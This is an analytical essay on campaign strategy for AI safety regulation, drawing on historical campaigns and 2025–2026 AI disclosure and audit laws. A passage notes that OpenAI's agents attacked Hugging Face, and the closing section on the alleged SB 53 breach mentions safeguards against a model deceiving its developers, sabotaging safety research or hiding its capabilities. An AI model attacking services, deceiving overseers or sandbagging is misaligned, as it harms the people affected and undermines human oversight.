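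Congress didn't pass a law, but Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in 2021. The police could still buy facial recognition from other suppliers, such as Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet. IBM's promise was also narrower than it sounded. In 2023 the company signed a contract with the British government for a biometrics system that would include matching faces.

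Some governments also reversed their bans. New Orleans prohibited police from using facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it again for investigating violent crimes in July 2022, when the city had one of the highest murder rates in the country. Virginia passed a law in 2021 that stopped most local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission. A year later, the legislature permitted its use if the software was at least 98% accurate for every demographic group in federal testing.

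Virginia's condition shows what can happen to a demand based on a technology's errors. Much of the early criticism was about software that worked badly on women and people with dark skin, and some innocent Black men had gone to jail because of a false match. When the software improved, legislators could say they had dealt with the complaint. But people who worried mainly about mass surveillance had more reason to fear accurate software than inaccurate software. Rosert and Sauer's warning about autonomous weapons applies here almost unchanged. If an AI model warrants a pause, the warning also applies to campaigners who object to it mainly because it fails a test that its successor will pass.

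### A ban or rules

Groups that agreed facial recognition was dangerous asked for different things. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, wanted a complete federal ban on government use. It thought rules would make the technology respectable and that police forces would find ways around the rules. Microsoft supported a Washington State law, passed in March 2020, that let agencies use facial recognition if they published reports on it, tested it and usually got a warrant to track people. The ACLU opposed that law as too weak.

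A ban is simpler to enforce than rules, because any use breaks it, while rules require somebody to read reports and check warrants. But rules can deal with cases that make a ban hard to defend, such as a search for a kidnapped child, and voters may be less inclined to repeal rules after a terrible crime.

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false facial recognition match, and the ACLU helped him sue. Under the 2024 settlement, officers can't arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, or show witnesses a line-up based only on one. These rules protect people from the mistake the police made with Williams, but the police can still scan faces.

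The European Union also reached a compromise. The Reclaim Your Face coalition had asked for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes. The rules for searching recorded video are looser. As with New York's RAISE Act, there is no way to know whether the coalition won more than it would have by asking only for warrants, or whether lawmakers would have drawn the line in the same place anyway.

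### Greenpeace and Apple

Greenpeace's campaign against Apple was smaller than any of these and produced a result sooner. In August 2006 the group published a guide that scored electronics companies on their use of toxic chemicals and on recycling. Apple ranked near the bottom, and by December it was last. In September Greenpeace launched Green My Apple and asked the company to remove two groups of substances and to take back its old products for free wherever it sold new ones.

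The substances were PVC, a plastic, and brominated flame retardants. Both can release very poisonous chemicals when burned, and workers in parts of Asia and Africa burned old electronics to recover the metal. Greenpeace did not ask for a completely non-toxic computer, which nobody knew how to make. Manufacturers had substitutes for much of the PVC and the flame retardants, and Dell had already promised to phase both out, so Apple would have found it difficult to call the request impossible.

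From July 2006, European law restricted six substances in electronics, including lead, mercury and some flame retardants, but it did not restrict PVC. Greenpeace was asking Apple to go somewhat further than the law required.

Greenpeace also chose to target Apple, though other companies sold far more computers, because Apple cared a great deal about its image and had devoted customers. Greenpeace spoke to those customers as fellow fans, built a website that imitated Apple's, and invited them to design advertisements. Some shareholders were pressing the company on the same issues.

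On 2 May 2007, about eight months after the launch, Steve Jobs published a letter, *A Greener Apple*. He promised to remove PVC and brominated flame retardants from Apple's products by the end of 2008 and to recycle much more. Greenpeace celebrated, but pointed out that customers outside the United States still had no promise of the take-back service it had asked for. By the deadline, Apple had removed the substances from most parts of its new computers. PVC stayed in power cords longer, partly because Apple needed safety regulators to approve a replacement.

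Jobs wrote that Apple had a policy of not discussing its plans and that it was already ahead of many competitors. If so, some of what Greenpeace won was an announcement of work under way. Greenpeace's guide gave companies credit for published policies and timetables, so a company that worked quietly would have scored badly. But a public date still let others catch Apple if it was late, as Greenpeace did with the power cords.

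The demands covered only part of the harm that Apple's products did. They left out working conditions in its suppliers' factories, which became a scandal after a series of suicides at Foxconn in 2010, and the electricity used by its data centres, which Greenpeace took up in a later campaign. They also didn't address how long a phone lasts or whether its owner can repair it.

### Comparing the campaigns

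| Campaign | Main demand | Who could grant it | Time to main result | What it won | What stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Total ban on antipersonnel mines | Each government, for its own forces | 5 years to signing | Treaty with about 160 members today | Anti-vehicle mines, cluster munitions; US, Russia, China and others |
| Blinding lasers | Ban on weapons designed to blind permanently | CCW members, by consensus | 9 years from first proposal | Protocol that the great powers joined | Dazzling lasers, accidental blinding, production |
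| Autonomous weapons | First a full ban, later a ban on some and rules for the rest | CCW members by consensus, or willing states elsewhere | None after 13 years | Talks until 2028, with no agreed legal force | So far, everything in the demand |
| Facial recognition | Ban on government use; end of sales to police | City councils, legislatures, single companies | 4 months in San Francisco, 2 years at Amazon | Local bans, company pauses, some rules | Most private and federal use; other suppliers |
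| Apple | Remove two groups of substances; free take-back everywhere | Apple | 8 months | Dated promise on substances, largely kept | Worldwide take-back at first; labour, energy and repair |

The fastest wins came where one company or council could grant the demand alone and had to give up fairly little to comply. The breadth of the demand mattered less than one might expect. The landmine campaign asked for a total ban and got most of it, after governments tried stricter rules and found them inadequate. The killer robots campaign narrowed its immediate demand to a year of negotiations, but countries that wanted the weapons still refused.

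Campaigns also seem to do better when it is clear what their demands cover. Diplomats could define a blinding laser, and Apple's engineers could tell whether a cable contained PVC. Superintelligence, like an autonomous weapon, is harder to identify because it is defined by what it can do, and software that meets the definition may look much like software that doesn't.

But these are only five campaigns, and people remember four of them largely because they won something. A narrow demand that a company ignores usually leaves little record beyond an old web page, while a failed campaign for a global treaty still produces conferences and news stories. If groups made 200 narrow demands and 20 broad ones, and a tenth of each succeeded, someone who heard only of the winners would know of 20 narrow successes and two broad ones, and might wrongly conclude that narrow demands work ten times as well.

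Many proposed causes are also filtered out before a campaign starts, because no large organisation takes them up. In a book on what she calls lost causes, the political scientist Charli Carpenter examines why some issues win global attention and others don't. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* describes the killer robots campaign as one of her cases. That campaign still hasn't won a treaty, but by her account it is a success of a sort because it got large organisations to take up its issue.

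The weapons campaigns aren't independent of each other either. Human Rights Watch worked on all three, and Goose, Williams and their colleague Mary Wareham worked on both landmines and killer robots. If they were unusually good at choosing winnable campaigns or at handling diplomats, their skill could explain some of the early successes. They also used the same plan against killer robots, the one case where it hasn't worked.

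As with state AI bills, a fair comparison of campaigns needs to include the ones that soon gave up, and few studies of narrow campaigns include them. Even the animal charities, which keep better records than most, mainly publish the pledges companies have made. A list of every company they asked, with the date and the company's answer, would be more useful to someone deciding what to ask of an AI developer.

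## Does a small win lead to a larger one or take its place?

Campaigners disagree about what happens after they win a narrow demand, and better records of how often companies and governments grant such demands would not settle the question. Weick expected a small win to attract allies and make the next one easier. Others expect the public to relax, politicians to move on, and the company to advertise itself as more responsible.

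A short calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a narrow campaign wins with probability *p*. The win is worth *v* in itself, and it changes the chance of reaching the full goal, which is worth *V*, by an amount *D*. A broad campaign that takes the same effort changes that chance by *B*. On average, the narrow campaign is worth *p*(*v* + *DV*) and the broad one is worth *BV*, so the narrow campaign is better when

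*p*(*v* + *DV*) > *BV*.

Take *p* = 0.4, *v* = 1, *V* = 100 and *B* = 0.005. These numbers are invented.

| Effect of the small win on the chance of the full goal (*D*) | Narrow campaign | Broad campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it by one percentage point (+0.01) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No effect (0) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lowers it by one percentage point (−0.01) | 0 | 0.5 |

Which campaign does better depends on the sign and size of *D*. With these numbers, the two campaigns tie when *D* is a quarter of a percentage point, which is far too small for a pollster or a historian to detect.

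The answer also depends on how much is at stake. If *V* is 10,000 instead of 100, the small win's own value hardly counts, and *D* has to exceed about 1.2 percentage points for the narrow campaign to be better. Someone who thinks everybody's life is at risk should therefore judge a safety report almost entirely by what it leads to.

Nobody can observe *D* directly, because that would require knowing what would have happened if the campaign hadn't won. The best available evidence comes from movements that won part of what they wanted and kept campaigning.

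### The slave trade before slavery

On 22 May 1787, twelve men in London formed a committee to end the British slave trade. At a meeting on 7 June the committee wanted a permanent name, so it had to decide whether to oppose the trade in people from Africa, slavery in the colonies, or both. Thomas Clarkson, a founding member, writes in *The History of the Rise, Progress and Accomplishment of the Abolition* that the members soon agreed that aiming at both would be attempting too much and might lose them everything.

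They believed that ending either evil would eventually end the other. If planters couldn't buy new captives, they would have to keep alive the people they already held. They would punish them less and help them raise children, and little by little the enslaved would come closer to freedom. If planters improved their treatment first, births would supply the labour and the trade would wither. The committee therefore chose between the two on practical grounds:

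- Parliament had an undisputed right to regulate commerce, but it might not have the right to interfere inside colonies that had their own legislatures;
- the navy and the customs houses could enforce a ban on the trade, but nobody could make sure that planters obeyed a law in the middle of an island;
- the committee could deny that it meant to take the planters' property or to free people whom its opponents called unfit for freedom;
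- an attack on slavery alone wouldn't end the trade by any particular date, because planters could keep opening new plantations.

Granville Sharp, who had fought in the English courts for people escaping slavery, disagreed. According to Harmer's chronology, he wanted the programme to include slavery itself. The other members refused but made him their chairman. Clarkson's account of the meeting doesn't mention his dissent.

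The committee's demand was narrow only by comparison with Sharp's. The committee asked Parliament to close a large branch of British commerce, and Parliament took twenty years to do it. Clarkson believed the committee couldn't have succeeded "for years to come, if ever" if it had campaigned against slavery itself. He was defending his own side's decision, but he was probably right about the 1790s, because the House of Commons rejected even a ban on the trade in 1791.

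The campaign's clearest example of a mild measure replacing a strong one came a year later, when Henry Dundas, the home secretary, persuaded the Commons to support abolishing the trade "gradually". Members then chose 1796 as the date. The House of Lords delayed the question by deciding to hear evidence, and in 1793 the Commons declined to renew its own resolution. Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807, eleven years after the deadline. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls Dundas a "great delayer" of abolition. His defenders reply that the Lords would have blocked an immediate ban too, in which case "gradually" did the campaign no harm.

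Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, but the law was weak at first. According to the preface to the 1839 edition of Clarkson's history, the law punished traders only by taking their money and ships, and a trader could still make a good profit if one voyage in three or four succeeded. In 1811 Parliament made slave trading a felony punishable by transportation to a penal colony. That stopped most British traders, but in 1839 ships under other flags were still carrying more than 100,000 people a year to Cuba and Brazil.

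The committee's theory about slavery was wrong. Planters didn't improve conditions enough for slavery to fade away, and in 1823 abolitionists had to begin a separate campaign against it. They also asked for gradual change at first. Elizabeth Heyrick, a campaigner from Leicester, attacked this approach in her 1824 pamphlet *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*, and most of the movement adopted her view over the next few years. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. It paid the owners £20 million and kept most of the people it freed working for them as "apprentices" until 1838.

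The 1807 ban on the slave trade probably helped bring about the 1833 law freeing enslaved people. Abolitionists founded the African Institution in 1807 to see that the ban was enforced, and as the British trade died away, the institution turned to the West Indies. Parliament also seems unlikely to have freed enslaved people in Jamaica while British ships were still delivering more of them. But the second law came 26 years after the first, and it followed a rebellion by tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica at the end of 1831 and the Reform Act of 1832, which abolished many of the parliamentary seats that the planters' allies had controlled. A historian who gives those events most of the credit would put *D* close to zero.

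### The 1963 test ban

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had discussed banning all tests but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. President Kennedy reassured his generals and the Senate by promising to continue an active underground testing programme.

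The signatories kept the treaty but went on testing underground. Boyer (1984) reports in *From Activism to Apathy* that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some of them with weapons fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. This comparison is a little unfair, because both superpowers had suspended testing for almost three of the earlier years. But of the roughly one thousand tests the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992, about two thirds came after the treaty. France and China never signed it, and they kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

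Meanwhile, the American movement against nuclear weapons collapsed. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, drew only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. The best-known group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), turned to other causes and in 1969 dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

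Boyer gives five reasons for the decline, and the treaty contributed directly to two of them. It made the danger seem smaller than it was, as later arms agreements did. It also made the danger harder to perceive. During the 1950s radioactive rain had fallen on Chicago, and scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in wheat and milk. Once the tests went underground, parents had no fallout to worry about and television had no mushroom clouds to show. Boyer's other reasons are the publicity for peaceful nuclear power, the reassuring theory that having nuclear weapons prevented their use, and the combination of the Vietnam War and a new student left with other priorities.

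The timing helps a little to separate these causes. The Student Peace Union collapsed about a year before the United States greatly expanded the war in Vietnam, so the war can't explain much of that collapse, though it explains more of what came later. In a 1969 poll, 63% of Americans named Vietnam as one of the country's most important problems and only 2% named nuclear war. The two causes overlapped at the University of Wisconsin, where a student disarmament group dropped the nuclear issue in autumn 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning.

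The historian Lawrence Wittner judges the treaty much more favorably. In Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023), he argues that it showed nuclear arms control was feasible and that many more treaties followed. The number of nuclear weapons in the world later fell from 70,000 to about 12,500. But it kept rising until the mid-1980s, more than twenty years after the treaty, and Wittner credits public pressure for much of the fall. A treaty banning all nuclear tests, the campaigners' original demand, opened for signature only in 1996 and has never entered into force.

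Boyer and Wittner could both be right, because they look at different periods. The treaty may have hurt the campaign for fifteen years and helped disarmament later. If a small win had the same effects for a movement that expects a catastrophe within fifteen years, the benefit would come too late.

The test ban treaty removed the part of the problem that people could see and left the rest in place. Disclosure demands on AI companies work differently, because a safety report removes none of the problem but makes some of it easier to see, as Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro did. People who read such a report may well worry more. But surely more people will hear only that the company now publishes reports, and they may worry less.

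### The carbon tax experiments

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this kind of complacency directly. In six experiments published in 2019, they asked people whether they would introduce an unpopular but effective policy, usually a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could also choose a mild policy, or had to decide on one first. For climate change, the mild policy had electricity companies sign customers up for green energy unless they opted out. For pensions, the mild policy was automatic enrolment in a savings plan, and the costly one was a higher social security tax. The table shows support for the costly policy in the main comparisons.

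| Who took part and what they chose between | Costly policy alone or first | With a mild policy on offer or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online; carbon tax and green energy | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of this design; same tax, same mild policy | 72% | 63% |
| Tax described as painful; mild policy on green energy | 45% | 26% |
| Tax described as painful; mild policy on pensions | 44% | 44% |
| Two decisions in a row; climate | 61% | 43% |
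| Two decisions in a row; pensions | 59% | 41% |
| Graduates of a public policy school; climate | 76% | 59% |

The most informative result is in the fourth row, where an unrelated mild policy did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so participants weren't just reluctant to approve two policies at once. They seem to have wanted to do something about climate change and chosen the cheaper way. People with training in policy did the same. Participants who considered the tax first supported the green energy plan as much as anyone else, so the effect ran in only one direction.

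Some results were weaker than others. The fall from 72% to 63% in the second row could have been due to chance, as could a fall from 46% to 38% in another group, who read a description that made the tax sound more painful.

In the final experiment, two pieces of information each removed the effect. Support for the carbon tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the green energy plan first. But it was 72% among people who read that the green energy plan would do little to reduce total emissions, and 73% among people who read that the government could use the carbon tax to lower other taxes. About 80% still supported the green energy plan after learning how little it would do. In Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, Ho concludes that governments can use mild policies without undermining stronger ones if they set realistic expectations.

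AI campaigners could easily copy the first method. When a company agrees to publish its safety tests, they can praise it and say in the same statement that it is still free to build whatever it likes. PauseAI came close to this in its campaign against Google DeepMind. But others will also describe the win. A governor who signs a bill wants to announce that he has made people safer, and he may be less eager to sign the next one if supporters of the first tell reporters that it does very little.

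These experiments can't give a value for *D*. The participants made hypothetical decisions within a few minutes, and none of them had spent years working for a carbon tax. A real campaign that wins has time to recruit people and try again. A drop of 15 percentage points in support also need not reduce the chance of a law by the same amount, particularly where the public has little say. The experiments show that a mild policy can weaken support for a strong one before anyone has adopted either. Campaigners who put both on the same leaflet should probably consider this.

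### From disclosure to audits

People who favour small steps have a recent example in AI law. SB 53, the disclosure law that California passed in 2025, left out the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. On 6 July 2026, nine months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires them, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the legislature largely modelled the rest of SB 315 on the California and New York laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also finds the three laws very similar.

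SB 315 requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year. This duty begins in January 2028, a year after most of the law, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors check whether the company follows its own safety framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a weak framework creates the same loophole as in California.

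California returned to the subject on 9 September, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 has a state agency write rules for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Mondaq (2026) reports that from 2029 these auditors will have to meet standards of independence and transparency and keep their records for at least ten years. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state couldn't let the industry "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The two laws mostly regulate auditors, and neither seems to require frontier developers to hire one. They would make such a requirement easier to add, because the state would already have a list of qualified auditors.

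SB 53 may have helped lead to SB 315 in Illinois. It gave Illinois legislators a text that another state had passed and that companies were already obeying. It also required companies to write safety frameworks, which auditors need in order to check compliance. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously and the Senate nearly so, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Those votes suggest that legislators didn't see the bill as experimental.

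Legislators wanted audits before SB 53 existed, as SB 1047 shows. McNerney introduced SB 813 and Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025, months before SB 53 became a disclosure bill. SB 53 can't have inspired them, although it may have helped them pass.

New York's experience suggests that SB 53 could also hold other states back. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says New York passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act, then quietly dropped it after months of negotiation that the industry heavily influenced. The final compromise followed SB 53, and without that law the industry would have had no milder text to offer. SB 53 may therefore have weakened New York's law in December 2025 and helped Illinois go further seven months later.

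Pritzker signed the Illinois law before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face later in July, so the AI incidents of summer 2026 don't explain it. The incidents could have helped in California, where the legislature didn't finish its work until 31 August. McNerney told CBS News that increasingly powerful systems posed significant risks, but he could have said that without the attack.

Company support is a better explanation for Illinois. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes a fierce technology lobby against SB 315 that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't join. When two of the companies that a law would regulate don't fight it, other opponents find it harder to say that nobody could comply. This explanation and the one based on SB 53 could both be true. If the two companies accepted audits because they already had to write and publish frameworks for California, their support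 was one way the first law led to the second. SB 53 had less to do with it if they wanted to look responsible before a federal debate.

SB 53 probably made the Illinois law, SB 315, easier to write and pass, but showing that it was the main cause would take more evidence. Early drafts of SB 315 would help. If the sponsors started with a copy of SB 53 and then added audits, the smaller law was a step toward the larger one. If they started with audits and borrowed California's wording later, SB 53 mostly saved them some drafting.

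PauseAI and ControlAI could infer little about *D* for their own goals from even a strong link between disclosure and audits. A legislature that moves from requiring safety frameworks to checking that companies follow them hasn't yet stopped any AI development. Audits might produce alarming findings that build support for a pause, or they might convince legislators that professionals are now handling the problem.

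### When a disclosure law becomes the limit

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, could make a small win the largest one available. Congress can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. If Congress adopted SB 53's rules as a ceiling, Illinois could no longer require audits and no state could pass anything stronger.

SB 53 is a natural candidate for a national standard because so many people find it acceptable. Wiener himself said in February 2026 that it would make a good one, according to Broadband Breakfast, though he called it absurd for Washington to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing too. State victories also strengthen the case for preemption. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, and a company that has to follow a different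 rule in every state has a good argument for a single national one. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports from Illinois that others hope the states are building a national standard by themselves. The states can do this only as long as Congress lets them.

A disclosure rule can protect the industry it regulates. Cigarette warnings in the United States informed people, but for decades the laws requiring them also protected tobacco companies from stricter states and from some lawsuits by smokers. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring a different one. A few years later, a second law strengthened the warning slightly and stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this second law also blocked some lawsuits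 by smokers who said the companies' advertising hadn't warned them adequately.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked officials to draft a federal standard that would override them. The order couldn't cancel SB 53 by itself, because only Congress or a court can do that. The industry's draft bill of October 2026 would also have overridden some state AI laws. When Newsom signed the audit bills, he called for strong national rules, but the statement CBS News quotes doesn't make clear whether he wanted states to be able to set stricter ones.

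Preemption could change the sign of *D*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state disclosure law raises the chance of a much stronger law by two percentage points if Congress leaves the states alone, and lowers it by six points if Congress turns disclosure into a ceiling. *D* is then positive only if the chance of a ceiling is below 25%.

This calculation treats the ceiling as a result of the disclosure law, but Congress might have imposed one anyway. The moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have put very little in their place. If no state had passed a disclosure law, the next attempt to block state laws might have left the country with no rules. Now that three large states have such laws, a member of Congress who wants to override them will probably have to offer voters something at least as good. State disclosure laws may therefore make a ceiling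 more likely and also raise it. Campaigners can't control which effect is larger, but they can refuse to support any federal bill that doesn't let states go further. Amodei's outline from November would mostly leave states that freedom.

### How long the next step takes

A small win that leads to a larger one is useful only if the larger one arrives in time. The three cases progressed at very different speeds.

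| Small win | Next step | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Britain bans the slave trade, 1807 | Britain passes a law to end slavery, 1833 | 26 years |
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | Treaty against all tests opens for signature, 1996 | 33 years |
| California requires disclosure, September 2025 | Illinois requires audits, July 2026 | 9 months |

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the abolitionists. He told Transformer that they changed the public's mind very quickly, although slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to abolish. Transformer counters that they took two decades to end the slave trade and about three more to end slavery itself, which would be too slow for people who expect AI to match human abilities soon.

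Forecasts of when AI will do so differ by decades. Some people at the leading companies expect it within two or three years, while many outside forecasters expect it around the middle of the century. Even a date of 2050 leaves only 24 years, slightly less than the abolitionists needed to get from their first law to their second. If the longer forecasts are right, a campaign that begins with disclosure has time to win several more steps, lose some of them and recover.

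Even the quick progress in Illinois looks slow if the short forecasts are right. Illinois's first audits aren't due until 2028, and California's rules for auditors start in 2029. If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2029, each large developer will have had two yearly audits in Illinois, both checking whether it followed rules it wrote itself.

Suppose the small win would raise the chance of the full goal by one percentage point, but only if there is time for the next step. With the numbers from the opening calculation, the narrow campaign is still better than the broad one as long as the chance of having enough time is above 25%.

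But a treaty also takes time, so the same deadline reduces the value of the broad campaign. If both campaigns are equally likely to run out of time, the narrow one is still worth more in this example, however short the time is, because a company can publish a report within weeks and the report is worth something immediately. That argument doesn't help someone who thinks a report is worth almost nothing compared with the danger. For them, the choice depends on which would come sooner, a ban passed in a hurry by a frightened government or one that follows years of reports and audits.

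## Are disclosure promises kept, and do they change what companies do?

A safety report makes AI safer only through what people do about it. The company has to publish the report, and someone has to read and check it. The company then has to lose money or reputation if the report shows bad practice or a broken promise, and fear of that loss has to change how it behaves. If each of these four steps works 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four work about 24% of the time. Companies sometimes improve their practices before anyone has read the report, because they don't want to publish an embarrassing figure.

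### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each question where they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised.

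The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. A company might guard its weights carefully and say nothing about how, because the details would help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The 53% is therefore closer to the share of promises an outsider can confirm than to the share companies kept. It also can't show that the promises changed anything, since a company could score a point for something it would have done anyway.

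The central Seoul promise is easier to check because a safety framework either exists or doesn't. When the deadline arrived in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully met the promise. Some of these companies had published something. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, soon listed a framework from Meta and a draft from xAI in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

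Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. By November 2025, eight of them still hadn't published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That 60% publication rate is worse than the food companies' 92% on cage-free pledges, even though writing a document costs far less than changing egg suppliers.

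It is also hard to hold companies to their published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, covering how each company finds, measures and reduces risks and who is responsible for doing so. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. They considered it more serious that the frameworks were often too vague for readers to predict what a company would do in a dangerous situation, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

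### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more than safety. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 questions about their main general-purpose model, including its training data, the computing power it used, its risks and its economic effects.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
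| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. The researchers relied on public information in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. This is decent evidence that companies will meet a narrow demand for information when somebody asks them directly and compares them with their competitors.

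The gain didn't last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The fall is probably smaller than it looks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the 2025 edition was the first to change the questions, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the researchers made several of them harder. They also scored some secretive companies for the first time. Six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, didn't prepare their own reports in 2025, so the researchers looked for the information themselves. This may account for part of Mistral's 37-point fall.

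However, some companies withdrew information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

These totals can mislead campaigners worried about losing control of AI, because a company can gain points by describing its carbon emissions or how it pays data workers. The findings on testing are more relevant to them. Most companies published results about their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model scored well because it was capable or because it had seen the answers in training.

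### Anthropic's changed pledge

A company can also keep publishing while it changes what it promises. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. It removed that pledge from the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic wouldn't pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

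Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It had hoped governments would turn policies like its own into rules for everyone, but they mostly hadn't. Establishing whether a model had crossed a danger threshold had proved harder than it expected, and it thought one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards.

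The first of these reasons is the usual objection to pausing alone, and it was just as strong in 2023. People who had trusted Anthropic because of the pledge could fairly complain that it lapsed as it was becoming difficult to keep. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and others promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. Anthropic could reply that the companies set those thresholds themselves and may take competitors' behaviour into account.

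In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish roadmaps of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Disclosure thus replaced a limit on what Anthropic would build, which is roughly the reverse of what PauseAI hopes disclosure will lead to. The new policy didn't rule out slowing down, and Anthropic later delayed training its next model, though it was no longer obliged to.

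### The first alleged breach of SB 53

California's SB 53 should make promises harder to break, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it.

The accusation was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report published with the model, describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and applied the label as a precaution.

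The Midas Project pointed out that the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, in case a model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. It argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said The Midas Project had misread it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). According to the safety report, OpenAI needed the extra safeguards only if a model had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for extended periods. OpenAI believed this model lacked that autonomy.

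Nathan Calvin of Encode, the youth organisation, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model, not in a document published with it.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't work alone for long. OpenAI said it had no definitive way of measuring this and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. In its report, OpenAI also advertised the new model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A task that runs for hours may still fall short of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, but the company would have to define the threshold.

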